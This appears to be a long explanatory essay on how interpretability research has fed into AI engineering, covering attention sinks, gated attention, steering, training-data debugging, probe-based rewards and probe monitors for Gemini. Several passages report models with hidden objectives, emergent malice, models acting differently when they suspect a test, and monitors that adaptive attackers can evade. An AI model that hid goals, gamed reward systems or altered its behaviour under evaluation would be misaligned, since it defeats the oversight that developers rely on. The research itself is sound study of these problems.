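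H3 also closed most of the gap with transformers on ordinary text. In models of about 125 million parameters, the older designs had perplexities of 24.9 and 24.0 (lower is better), H3 had 21.0 and a transformer had 20.6. With two attention layers added, H3 reached 19.6, and larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times faster than transformers. However, one of the older designs reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers, so a developer who had tried that combination without any diagnosis would have got nearly all of the improvement in prediction.

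Interpretability research contributed the idea that puzzles such as associative recall matter for real language. The puzzles use only a model's inputs and outputs, and any developer can run them. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) still uses associative recall to compare state space models. It notes that Mamba, a later design, learns this kind of recall without an explicit store of keys and values.

Commercial developers have since adopted hybrids. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* describes a model, released in September 2025, that uses standard attention in a quarter of its layers and an alternative that needs less computation in the rest. Alibaba kept some attention because the alternative is weak at recall, much the same weakness that Fu and colleagues had found. It chose the mixture through "systematic experiments", so trial and error led to a similar design.

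### Attention sinks

The next discovery came from trying to limit the memory that models use in long conversations. A model stores the numbers its attention heads need from each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, the KV cache, grows throughout a conversation. One way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's Llama 2 13B, keeping 1,024 tokens. The model's perplexity on a long book rose to 5,158, which means its predictions were useless. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

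Guangxuan Xiao, then an intern at Meta, found the reason by plotting the attention weights, as he recounts in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*. In most layers, a large share of the weight went to the first tokens, whatever the model was predicting. Softmax makes the weights add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, so a head has to put the unneeded weight somewhere. The first tokens are a convenient place because they are visible to all later ones. Xiao called them attention sinks.

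An invented example shows why removing the first tokens does so much damage. Suppose an attention head gives the first token a score of 5 and ten irrelevant tokens a score of 0. The first token then gets about 94% of the weight, and the other ten share 6%. If the developer deletes the first token, the other ten share 100%, and the head passes on their information at about 16 times its former strength.

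The words at the start hardly matter. When the team replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60. When the sinks were kept, models ran stably over 4 million tokens, up to 22.2 times faster than a method that recomputes the whole window for each new token. The models still could not recall anything that had dropped out of the window. Intel added the method to its software in October 2023, followed by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, in December and NVIDIA in January 2024.

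Behavioural testing revealed this fault but gave little reason to suspect the first token, though someone might have found the fix by accident, for instance by always keeping a conversation's opening instructions. Researchers had already noticed that BERT, an earlier Google model, concentrated attention on punctuation and separators, and had suggested that this let an attention head do nothing. That observation became commercially useful only when it explained an expensive failure.

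A further step was to change the formula so that a head no longer needs a sink. Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

w_i = e^(x_i) / (1 + e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_N))

If every score is very low, every weight can now be close to zero. Xiao and colleagues tried this in a 160-million-parameter model, but it still needed some of its initial tokens. Adding a special learned token to the start of every training text worked better, and the model then needed only that token.

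OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a version in which each head has its own learned value for the added number. This lets the head "pay no attention to any tokens", and the card cites both Miller's proposal and the work on attention sinks. This is the clearest case of a leading American developer building a finding about internals into a released model. How much OpenAI gained is unknown because its description of the design doesn't compare results with and without the change. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) says only that the change reportedly made training more stable. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the gpt-oss models may still depend on extremely large activations at the first token, so the redesign may not have removed the behavior it was meant to replace.

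### Gated attention

Alibaba's Qwen team did publish a measured comparison. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each head's output:

y′ = y · σ(x · w)

Here y is one number in the output, x is the list of activations for the current token, w is a list of learned weights, and σ gives a number between 0 and 1, as in the probe for invented citations. When the gate is close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whatever its attention weights add up to.

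In a model with 15 billion parameters, the best gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. Adding a similar or larger number of parameters elsewhere lowered perplexity to 5.953 at best. The gate increased running time by less than 2% and cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

Training also became more stable with gating. Doubling the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) raised one ungated model's perplexity from 7.4 to 9.2, while the gated version's stayed at 7.3. The largest difference appeared when the team extended the models to handle texts far longer than those they had trained on. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long-text tasks, and the ungated one scored 31.7.

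Qiu and colleagues arrived at this design by experiment rather than from the discovery of sinks. Gates have been common in neural networks since the LSTM, and the team compared more than 30 variants, picked the best by its results, and then investigated why it worked. Removing the sink was part of their explanation. To check it, they restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could no longer shut off a head. The first token's share of attention went back up to 45.1%, but perplexity was 5.900, which means nearly half of the improvement came without removing the sink. The team attributes that part to the gate making each head's calculation more expressive.

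There is a stronger case that knowledge of internals led to an earlier gate. Qiu and colleagues note that a team in 2023 used gates in BERT and in image models to stop extreme concentrations of attention and the outlying activations that come with them, because these made the models hard to compress. That team designed its gate to remove a fault it had seen inside the model. The Qwen team showed that a gate also improves large language models, which trial and error was enough to establish.

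Alibaba put the gate into Qwen3-Next and said that it helps eliminate attention sinks and keeps calculations numerically stable. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Alibaba Cloud quotes the selection committee as expecting the idea "to be widely adopted". Adoption so far is uneven. According to *Qwen3.5*, a commentary on the Hugging Face site, the 2026 model of that name keeps Qwen3-Next's hybrid approach, while other Chinese developers have followed designs from DeepSeek. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their flagship models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models contain gates.

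*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and finds that researchers began to exploit attention sinks in 2023, to explain them in 2024 and to design them out in 2025. Even in this best case for interpretability, the first useful product did not require a detailed explanation.

### Retrieval heads and cheaper memory

A common test of how well models use long texts hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) traces success on this test to a specific set of attention heads. When the model needs a fact from the document, these heads give high weight to the relevant tokens and copy them into the answer. When the heads are inactive, the model is more likely to make something up.

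This suggests a way to save memory, since most heads may not need the whole document. *DuoAttention* (2024) divides the heads into retrieval heads, which keep a full cache, and the more numerous streaming heads, which keep only recent tokens and the attention sinks. Limiting the retrieval heads' cache badly damaged a model's ability to find a password hidden in a long text, while limiting the streaming heads' cache made little difference.

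Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a quarter of the heads need all 100,000 tokens of a document and the rest need only 1,000. The cache then shrinks to about 26% of its full size. This would save considerable memory for a company that serves many long conversations at once, and the method also works on models that have already finished training.

But developers had already found another way to get much of this saving. The gpt-oss models alternate between layers that attend only to a window of 128 tokens and layers that attend to the whole context. According to OpenAI's model card, this pattern follows GPT-3, from 2020, four years before the work on retrieval heads. A developer can build in this division before training and let the model adapt to it, without knowing which heads would have done the retrieval. Knowledge of individual heads is most useful for a model already trained without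 the division.

### A theory that saves tuning runs

Maximal update parametrization, which Greg Yang and colleagues set out in a 2022 paper, is harder to classify. Developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate before a training run. The best values for a small model often fail in a larger one, because a layer with more neurons has more weights, and adjusting them all with the same learning rate can change the layer's activations too much. Testing many settings on the large model would be too expensive.

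Yang's team used the mathematics of very wide networks to work out how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should vary with its width. Under these rules, activations change by about the same amount at each training step, however wide the layer is. The best settings then stay almost the same as the model grows, so a developer can find them on a small model and copy them to the large one. The team tuned a model of 40 million parameters, copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run.

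The theory deals only with the size of activations. Its rules follow from the equations of training, and nobody had to look inside a trained model to learn what it represents, so the theory falls just outside what counts as understanding internals. Like thermodynamics, it predicts how a quantity behaves in bulk, and engineers can use its predictions to decide what to change. Developers already had rules of thumb for reducing the learning rate in larger models, so they might have found similar rules by fitting results from several model sizes, at a higher cost.

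### How large a share

The biggest recent advance, reinforcement learning for reasoning, owes much less to the study of internals than these cases do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method sharply improved models' reasoning while the models largely remained black boxes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced answers that mixed languages. It fixed this by training first on worked examples, and could judge the fix from the model's outputs. Research on activations, done after the method was already in use, suggests that models have much of the ability to reason before this training, which mainly teaches them when to use it.

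Alibaba's list of changes in Qwen3-Next is a small sample of ordinary engineering. It has about eight items, including the mixture of attention types, wider heads, and a design that uses only about 3 billion of the model's 80 billion parameters for each token. Two are connected to something that engineers saw in weights or activations. One is the gate, and the other is a new way of normalising activations, which Alibaba adopted after noticing that some of the weights controlling this step in its previous models had become abnormally large. The base model took 9.3% as much computation to train as the older Qwen3-32B and did better on most benchmarks, but Alibaba does not say how much either change contributed.

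The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much extra training computation would match the gate's benefit. If b is 0.1, the fall in perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 is equivalent to using about 29% more computation. In a smaller model that the team trained on almost nine times as much text, perplexity fell only from 6.180 to 6.130, which is equivalent to about 5% more. Better algorithms brought an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that pace, the gate's benefit equals between two and a half weeks and a little over three months of algorithmic progress.

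Giving the discovery of sinks half the credit for the gate is generous, since the Qwen team found the gate by comparing variants. Even with half the credit, the discovery would account for roughly 1% to 5% of the algorithmic progress in the three years between H3 and Qwen3-Next. This estimate leaves out gains from more efficient caches and more stable training, and anything companies have kept secret, so the true share could be several times larger, though still a minority.

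### The debate over speeding up capabilities

People who worry about AI risk had argued for years about whether interpretability research would make this kind of contribution. Some predicted that it would be dual-use, helping developers build more powerful models as well as helping researchers check them. People took up the argument again on an online forum when Amodei published his essay in April 2025. One participant had doubted the prediction because they expected that interpretability would not become good enough to compete with direct work on capabilities, but saw Amodei's interest in commercial uses as a possible reason to reconsider. Another complained that the essay embraced a short-term advantage in capabilities while presenting the research as safety work. Elsewhere on the forum, a more commercially minded sceptic suggested that a company might use interpretability to pick the training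 data that most improves a benchmark score, but thought the methods were expensive and researchers already had a good idea of which data would help.

The dual-use prediction was right that work on internals would influence how models are built. Anthropic presented its work on induction heads partly as groundwork for making models safer, and less than ten months later Fu and colleagues, who worked elsewhere, were using it to design a faster architecture. Work that began with attention sinks reached an OpenAI model within two years. The doubter's original expectation has held up better on the size of the effect, since none of these changes compares with the transformer or reinforcement learning.

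The useful findings were much simpler than those most people now associate with interpretability. Xiao found attention sinks by plotting attention weights, and Alibaba's engineers noticed that some weights were too large. Neither needed a sparse autoencoder or an attribution graph, and any competent training team can make such checks. The attention-sink finding appeared in an open paper, and within a few months companies that had no part in the research were offering the fix to their users.

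## Using internals to steer and debug training

Attention sinks and gates concern a model's design, which developers settle before training. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, wants developers to use knowledge of internals while a model trains. He describes today's method as guess-and-check in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). A developer trains a model, evaluates it, changes the data or settings in a way that might help, and trains again, hoping that the evaluations catch everything that matters. Each round is expensive, and the developer learns what went wrong only afterward.

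### Choosing what a model learns

McGrath's alternative, which he calls intentional design, is to control what a model learns from each training example. His example is a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. At present the developer has to accept both effects or throw the text away.

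Goodfire separates the lessons by taking apart the gradient, the set of numbers that tells the training procedure which way to adjust the model. A sparse autoencoder supplies a direction d for each feature. For every feature, Goodfire then calculates a score:

s = average over tokens of z · (d · g)

Here z is how active the feature is on a token, and g is the gradient at that token's activations. A score far from zero means training on this text would noticeably change how the model uses the feature. Besides maths and pirate speech, training on the text would have strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So", which are unrelated to arithmetic.

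It is tempting to delete the pirate part of the gradient and keep the rest. If d is the pirate direction, scaled to length 1, the developer can subtract it:

g′ = g − (g · d)d

The corrected gradient g′ no longer pushes the model along d. But McGrath reports that this eventually fails because the model learns to express the concept another way. The training text is still full of pirate speech, so learning to talk that way still improves the model's predictions, and many other adjustments to the weights would achieve this. He concludes that developers should remove what leads the model to learn the unwanted behavior rather than work against the training procedure.

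Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, are one way to use a model's internals to steer and debug training. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can compute the vector from only a plain-language description of the trait. The procedure collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then subtracts the second group's average activations from the first's.

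A developer can use the vector to watch for the trait or to suppress it in a finished model. It can also add the vector to the activations during training to limit how much of the trait the model learns. If the vector already makes the model talk like a pirate, pirate speech in the training text no longer causes prediction errors, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. When the developer removes the vector after training, the pirate speech should disappear too. Anthropic reported that this method limited unwanted traits in two small open models with little loss of general ability.

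A developer can do much the same without looking inside the model. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction such as "talk like a pirate" to the training examples and leaves it out afterwards, so that the model associates the style with the instruction. McGrath concedes that other ordinary methods would also solve his example, such as generating maths solutions without pirate speech. He says the advantages of his approach are that it works on each example during the training run and needs no extra data.

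*Anatomy of Post-Training*, a Goodfire study by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), compared several of these methods. The researchers planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in a model by rewriting the responses to 5% of the prompts in its training data. Adding a vector and adding a prompt during training each greatly reduced these traits. Results on real training data were more mixed. When the team tried to make models refuse harmful requests more often, prompting did not give consistent improvements, so they dropped it. Their first attempt with vectors also went badly because training weakened the vector's effect. The method worked better only after they applied the vector to the responses the model was learning to avoid.

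### Rewards read from activations

Goodfire's most detailed demonstration concerns invented facts. In reinforcement learning, a program can score maths or code with little compute, but checking a long factual answer requires web searches and a capable model to interpret the results. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of that checking with probes on Gemma 3 12B, an openly available Google model.

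One team began with an expensive process in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers to about 20,000 questions and used web search to label each one as supported or invented. The team then trained one probe on Gemma's activations to find claims and a second to estimate whether a claim was invented. On separate test data, the second probe had an AUC of 0.94.

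When the second probe flags a claim, the system opens a side conversation and asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained to imitate Gemini's verdicts, score the retractions and corrections. The reward multiplies the relevant probe's score by ratings for clear writing and staying on topic, so a vague or irrelevant correction gets a low reward.

A model rewarded according to its own activations could learn to produce activations that score well while continuing to write falsehoods. The team therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the training model's text, so the training model could raise its score only by writing different text. It might still have found wording that raised its score without being more truthful, as can happen with any automated judge, but the team saw no sign of this. The probes chose corrections equally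 well from the trained model's activations, so a company would not have to run both copies once the model is in use.

The team estimated that using Gemini with web search to score the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,064. The probes cost about $3,818, roughly a ninetieth as much. That figure covers the computation for the rewards but not the Gemini labels used to train the probes, which the developer also has to pay for. Gemini with web search is also an expensive judge, and a small model trained to imitate it from the text alone might have closed part of the gap.

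The team did test one low-compute behavioural method, asking Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. When each method chose among 256 candidate corrections, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about which corrections were good that its ratings missed. This is direct evidence for the second premise, that internals can beat outputs, although only against a model judging itself.

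The full system produced 58% fewer invented claims than the original model. Of every 100 claims the original model would have invented, 10 disappear because the trained model invents less, and 35 disappear because the system inserts corrections into the answer as the model writes it, and the model is then more careful in the rest of the text. Another 13 disappear because a correction resolves an error the model has already made.

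A company that sold the trained model alone could therefore promise a reduction of about 10%. To offer the other 48 points, it would have to run the probes on every answer, generate 32 candidate responses whenever a probe flagged a problem, and accept answers with corrections partway through. This suits a developer that serves its own model, since it controls the activations and the computers, but the product is more expensive. The reduction fell to 31% when the corrections were kept out of the running text. The original Gemma, with the probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, also achieved a reduction of about 31%, so a rival could get around half the benefit without the new training.

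Most customers would also see more withdrawals than corrections. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's fabrications. Of those, the system corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%, so a law firm would still have to check every reference.

Without inserted corrections, the trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so the improvement did not come from saying less. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose its answers 50.9% of the time. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, though it lost two points on MMLU. But Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the probes may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, which the evaluation would count as successes. The team checked samples by hand to guard against this. They also found that repeated corrections occasionally made an answer break down.

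### Steering a finished model

A developer can also steer a finished model without further training by changing its internals. The obvious alternative is to add a sentence to the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the models work a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. The study sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers.

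A separate language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings a, b and c:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method can't score well by producing incoherent text about bridges.

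The team also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text, measured by AUC.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 | not tested |
| The team's own trained steering method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of average activations, as in persona vectors | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |

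Prompting steered the models better than the other methods, with a wide lead on the larger model. The paper's own method nearly matched it on the smaller model, but on the larger one prompting's score rose to about 1.07, while the other methods' scores stayed about the same or fell. If larger models generally follow instructions better, frontier developers have less to gain from steering through internals than researchers working with small models.

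Internals did better at detection, where the simplest activation method slightly outperformed asking a language model. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the advantage was small on these synthetic texts.

Sparse autoencoders may have performed poorly partly because the features were badly chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by comparing them with the tags that people attach to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, steering came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that had scored 0.615 in AxBench, but still did worse than prompting.

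The comparison somewhat favours the features, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only those that matched a tag well, whereas a developer usually starts with a behaviour it wants and may have no good feature for it. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think this makes it less useful in production. AxBench also found that stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method.

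Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, agrees up to a point. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Thinking in Silico*, he calls steering "cheating as a solution". He considers it excellent proof that researchers have found a mechanism that matters, but thinks the goal is a model that behaves correctly without it. He also thinks much of the damage from steering comes from doing it in straight lines. Models represent the days of the week roughly as a circle, so a straight push from Monday to Friday passes through the middle of the circle, which does not correspond to any day. Goodfire reports better results when steering follows the curve.

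Steering has a stronger case where users can easily override a prompt. A user can often persuade a model to ignore its instructions but can't remove a change to its activations by typing. The AxBench scores don't measure how well steering resists being overridden. They also provide little evidence about whether a developer could remove a fault, since the task was to add a topic that a user could request in one sentence.

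### Finding faults in the training data

Knowledge of internals may be more useful before training than after it. Preference training, a common part of post-training, uses pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the better responses more probable, but the model also learns other traits those responses tend to share, such as length, emojis or playing along with the user.

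In theory, the best possible model after such training is the original model with its probabilities reweighted:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, r is the reward that the preferences imply, and β sets how close the new model must stay to the old one. If the reward rises with an unintended property, responses with that property become more likely. Bhalla and colleagues tried to find these properties before training. They ran both responses in each pair through a sparse autoencoder and recorded which groups of features were more active in the preferred response. Training should make those features more common in the model's own responses.

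The predictions were tested on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs from the research institute Ai2. Across whole categories of response, they accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features actually changed (R² = 0.9). For behaviour that appeared only with particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. These groups of prompts often made up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

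Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training on Dolci made models more willing to help with harmful requests, especially when the user presented them as fiction. It also made a model add links to answers on sensitive topics, and the links almost never worked because the model had invented them. After training, the model also praised users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics, and it became enthusiastic about a kind of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the nearby fish.

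Behavioural methods would have caught some of this. Standard safety benchmarks measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, and Ai2 (2026), which built the dataset, acknowledges that researchers knew to test for it. Analysing internals helped explain why the model complied, by leading Goodfire to preferred responses that accepted the fictional framing. The fish stories are the clearest example in these experiments of a fault that internals revealed before anyone had thought to test for it, though a developer is unlikely to lose many customers over something so trivial.

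A language model could also have read all 260,000 pairs and flagged anything odd. Goodfire argues that such a reader would have to predict what the model being trained will learn, while features show which concepts that model uses. The argument is plausible, but the announcement doesn't compare the two methods. Developers would most want to see that comparison, since reading data with a language model is inexpensive and doesn't require a sparse autoencoder.

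Once the developer knows the cause, it can filter out the responsible examples or change the reward. Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of the feature's score s:

r′ = r − λs

Suppose two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, and the first scores higher only because it contains links. If s is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, subtracting λs with λ set to 1 makes the rewards equal and removes the incentive to add links. A developer can also reverse the sign to encourage a property. On models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the method that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the general improvement from training.

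Other repairs were less successful. The best method reduced the four context-specific behaviours on average, but the change was statistically reliable only for the invented links, which still did not return to their earlier level. Filtering out the odd fan fiction by searching for telltale text did not fully stop the model from writing it, probably because an earlier stage of training contained many more such stories. Attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold type, usually had the side effect of reducing other kinds.

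Balsam says that filtering data and shaping rewards had roughly the same effects, with about as much collateral damage. If so, a developer that knows which examples cause a fault can often fix it by deleting them, which is an ordinary behavioural repair. The advantage lies in identifying those examples, and it matters most when the fault would otherwise force another training run or delay a release.

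Goodfire did something similar with an earlier Ai2 model, OLMo 2. It first noticed a harmful behaviour purely by comparing the model's behaviour before and after preference training. It then ranked the training examples by their likely influence and retrained the model after removing the top 30,000 or swapping their labels.

All these results come from open models, for which Ai2 publishes the data, the intermediate versions and the training recipe. Outsiders can't repeat this work on Claude or GPT, but Anthropic and OpenAI have the equivalent materials for their own models. Goodfire builds the method into Silico, a research platform that costs $1,000 a month per seat. Balsam says Goodfire has reproduced the results on models as large as Kimi K3, a leading open Chinese model.

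### Diagnosing finished models

The best argument for examining the internals of a finished model is that the model might hide its faults. Amodei compares testing a model for deception by talking to it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from the answer, but you would not rely on it.

In an exercise Anthropic published in March 2025, one group of researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting supposed flaws in the systems that rate AI answers. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

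Amodei cites the exercise as evidence for interpretability, though he claims only that some of the teams used interpretability productively. The three successful teams could also search the training data, where the researchers had planted texts about the supposed flaws. The exercise shows that access to a model and its data helps an auditor, but not how much of that help came from studying activations. Developers always have this access to their own models. The teams also knew that there was something to find.

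OpenAI studied a fault that had arisen unintentionally. By asking models ordinary questions, other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it malicious in unrelated conversations. In June 2025 OpenAI reported features inside GPT-4o that helped explain this. The most important was active on text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model malicious, and suppressing it made a malicious model behave better. The feature could also help predict which models would have the problem. But OpenAI also repaired the models by training them on a few hundred harmless examples, which a developer could have tried without finding any feature.

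Balsam describes a smaller case from a collection of strange language model answers assembled by the research organisation Transluce. Models were asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive the group home because everyone else has had eight, and they consistently answered yes. Here too, people noticed the fault by reading the output. A Goodfire researcher then traced the answer to one neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks. Amplifying it fixed the answer without apparent side effects.

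Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, provide evidence from commercial products. During tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic could read these remarks in the transcripts but could not tell from them how much of the model's good behaviour depended on its suspicion. Its researchers found directions in the activations that represented the suspicion and suppressed them, and the model then behaved worse in some tests. Behavioural methods, such as making a test more realistic, are a less direct way to find out what the model would do if it were less suspicious.

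In a less encouraging case from 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became more aggressive when Anthropic suppressed its features for security risks. The aggression was already visible in the model's behaviour. Researchers could tell from the internals that something relevant was happening, but they could not predict the result of changing it.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that engineers who claim to have found the faulty part of a machine should be able to identify the same part each time, predict what will happen when they change it, and say in advance what would prove them wrong. According to the paper, many current explanations of model internals fall short of this standard. The neuron for counting drinks comes closer than the security features did, although it was tested on only one question.

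### The goal for 2027

In his essay, Amodei set a goal for Anthropic that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagined a checkup, like a brain scan, that would probably reveal deception, power-seeking, weaknesses to manipulation and gaps in ability. His forecast in the same essay was more cautious than this goal. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

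Nobody has a list of all the problems in a frontier model, so nobody can tell whether a tool detects "most" of them. Researchers have measured detection rates for single faults that they already know how to label. In Prasad and colleagues' system, the probes caught between 56% and 61% of invented claims, and between 85% and 88% of their alarms were correct. Although the probes caught a majority, a company could not rely on a detector that misses around four in ten invented claims. Invented claims are also one of the easier cases, since web search can supply thousands of labelled examples, while no such labels exist for a hidden tendency to seek power.

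For faults that nobody has labelled, the best evidence is the work on Dolci. But it covers only what a model learns from one stage of training, and its predictions were much weaker for the rare, context-specific behaviours that ordinary tests are most likely to miss. Circuit tracing is more general, but it gave little insight into most of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried.

Since April 2025, researchers have progressed from explaining chosen examples to searching whole datasets, and AI agents now do some of the work. Balsam thinks the field has become good at reading models but has not solved how to rewrite them. The record of repairs supports him on rewriting. On reading, Anthropic will probably miss its goal if "reliably" means that a developer could trust the scan in place of behavioural tests. By the target date, interpretability could help explain most of the serious faults that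 behavioural tests find, which is less than Amodei described but still useful to developers.

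## Reading internals to monitor deployed models

Monitoring is the clearest commercial use of model internals so far. Developers pay for monitoring anyway, so a cheaper method saves money immediately. A monitor checks a model in use for one problem that the developer has already described, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and it can pass doubtful cases to a more thorough check. This is a narrower job than the checkup Amodei imagined, which would have to find faults that nobody had thought to look for.

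### Why a probe costs so little

The usual monitor is a second language model that reads and classifies the conversation. If it is about as capable as the model it monitors, it can double the cost of serving each user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind avoided most of this cost by using probes.

A probe is cheap because the activations already exist. The model has to compute them to answer the user, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. A linear probe for a whole request uses the same formula as the one for invented citations, averaged over the request's n tokens:

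p = σ((w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · h_n)/n + b)

Here h₁ to h_n are the activations for each token at one layer, and the probe raises an alarm when p passes a threshold. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each h has 4,096 numbers, so the probe does about 4,096 multiplications per token. The model does roughly 8 billion, one for each weight, so the probe adds about one part in two million to the computation.

A model produces activations whenever it runs, but only whoever runs it has access to them. A company that uses Claude or GPT over the internet receives only text. Collecting activations to train a probe on a very large model is a substantial job even for the model's owner. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the engineering this took for a model with a trillion parameters.

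### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because security professionals ask very similar questions for good reasons, and ordinary programmers often ask somewhat similar ones. The team compared its probes with three Gemini models prompted to classify each request.

The overall error in the table is a weighted average over nine sets of test data. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, since attacks are rare and a company almost never wants to block normal users. "Very long inputs" are prompts padded with code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens.

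| Detector | Overall error | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, legitimate security questions | Attacks missed in very long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 0.3% | 14.1% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| The probe the team selected | 2.6% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.7% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 55.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.2% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 99.1% |

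The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. The team reasonably calls its accuracy comparable to that of the language models, since all these figures have wide uncertainty, although its overall error was about 30% higher than Flash's. The probe raised half as many false alarms as Flash on legitimate security questions, but more than twice as many on ordinary requests.

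The simple probe fails on long inputs because it averages scores across tokens. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 tokens in a harmful request each score 10 and every harmless token scores −1. If the request has 100 tokens, the average is 1.2 and the probe raises an alarm. If it has 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the harmful tokens.

Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but then a misfire on any one of a long input's 900,000 tokens can cause a false alarm. One such probe raised false alarms on 82% of harmless long inputs. The selected probe averages scores within sliding windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens it has learned to attend to, and takes the highest window. It raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long inputs. Training a probe directly on long inputs also worked, but raised the cost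 of training 22-fold.

The team then combined the probe with a language model in a cascade, an arrangement in which a cheap detector decides the easy cases and passes on the rest. The cascade uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if p ≤ τ₁, treat the request as harmless;
- if τ₁ < p < τ₂, ask the language model;
- if p ≥ τ₂, treat the request as harmful.

A wider gap between the thresholds sends more requests to the language model, which accounts for nearly all of the cost. A cascade of the probe and Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash, and it rose when the cascade sent more. The probe and the language model evidently make different mistakes, so adding the probe improves accuracy as well as reducing cost. However, the error bars overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is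 less certain than the saving.

Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this work. They also say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

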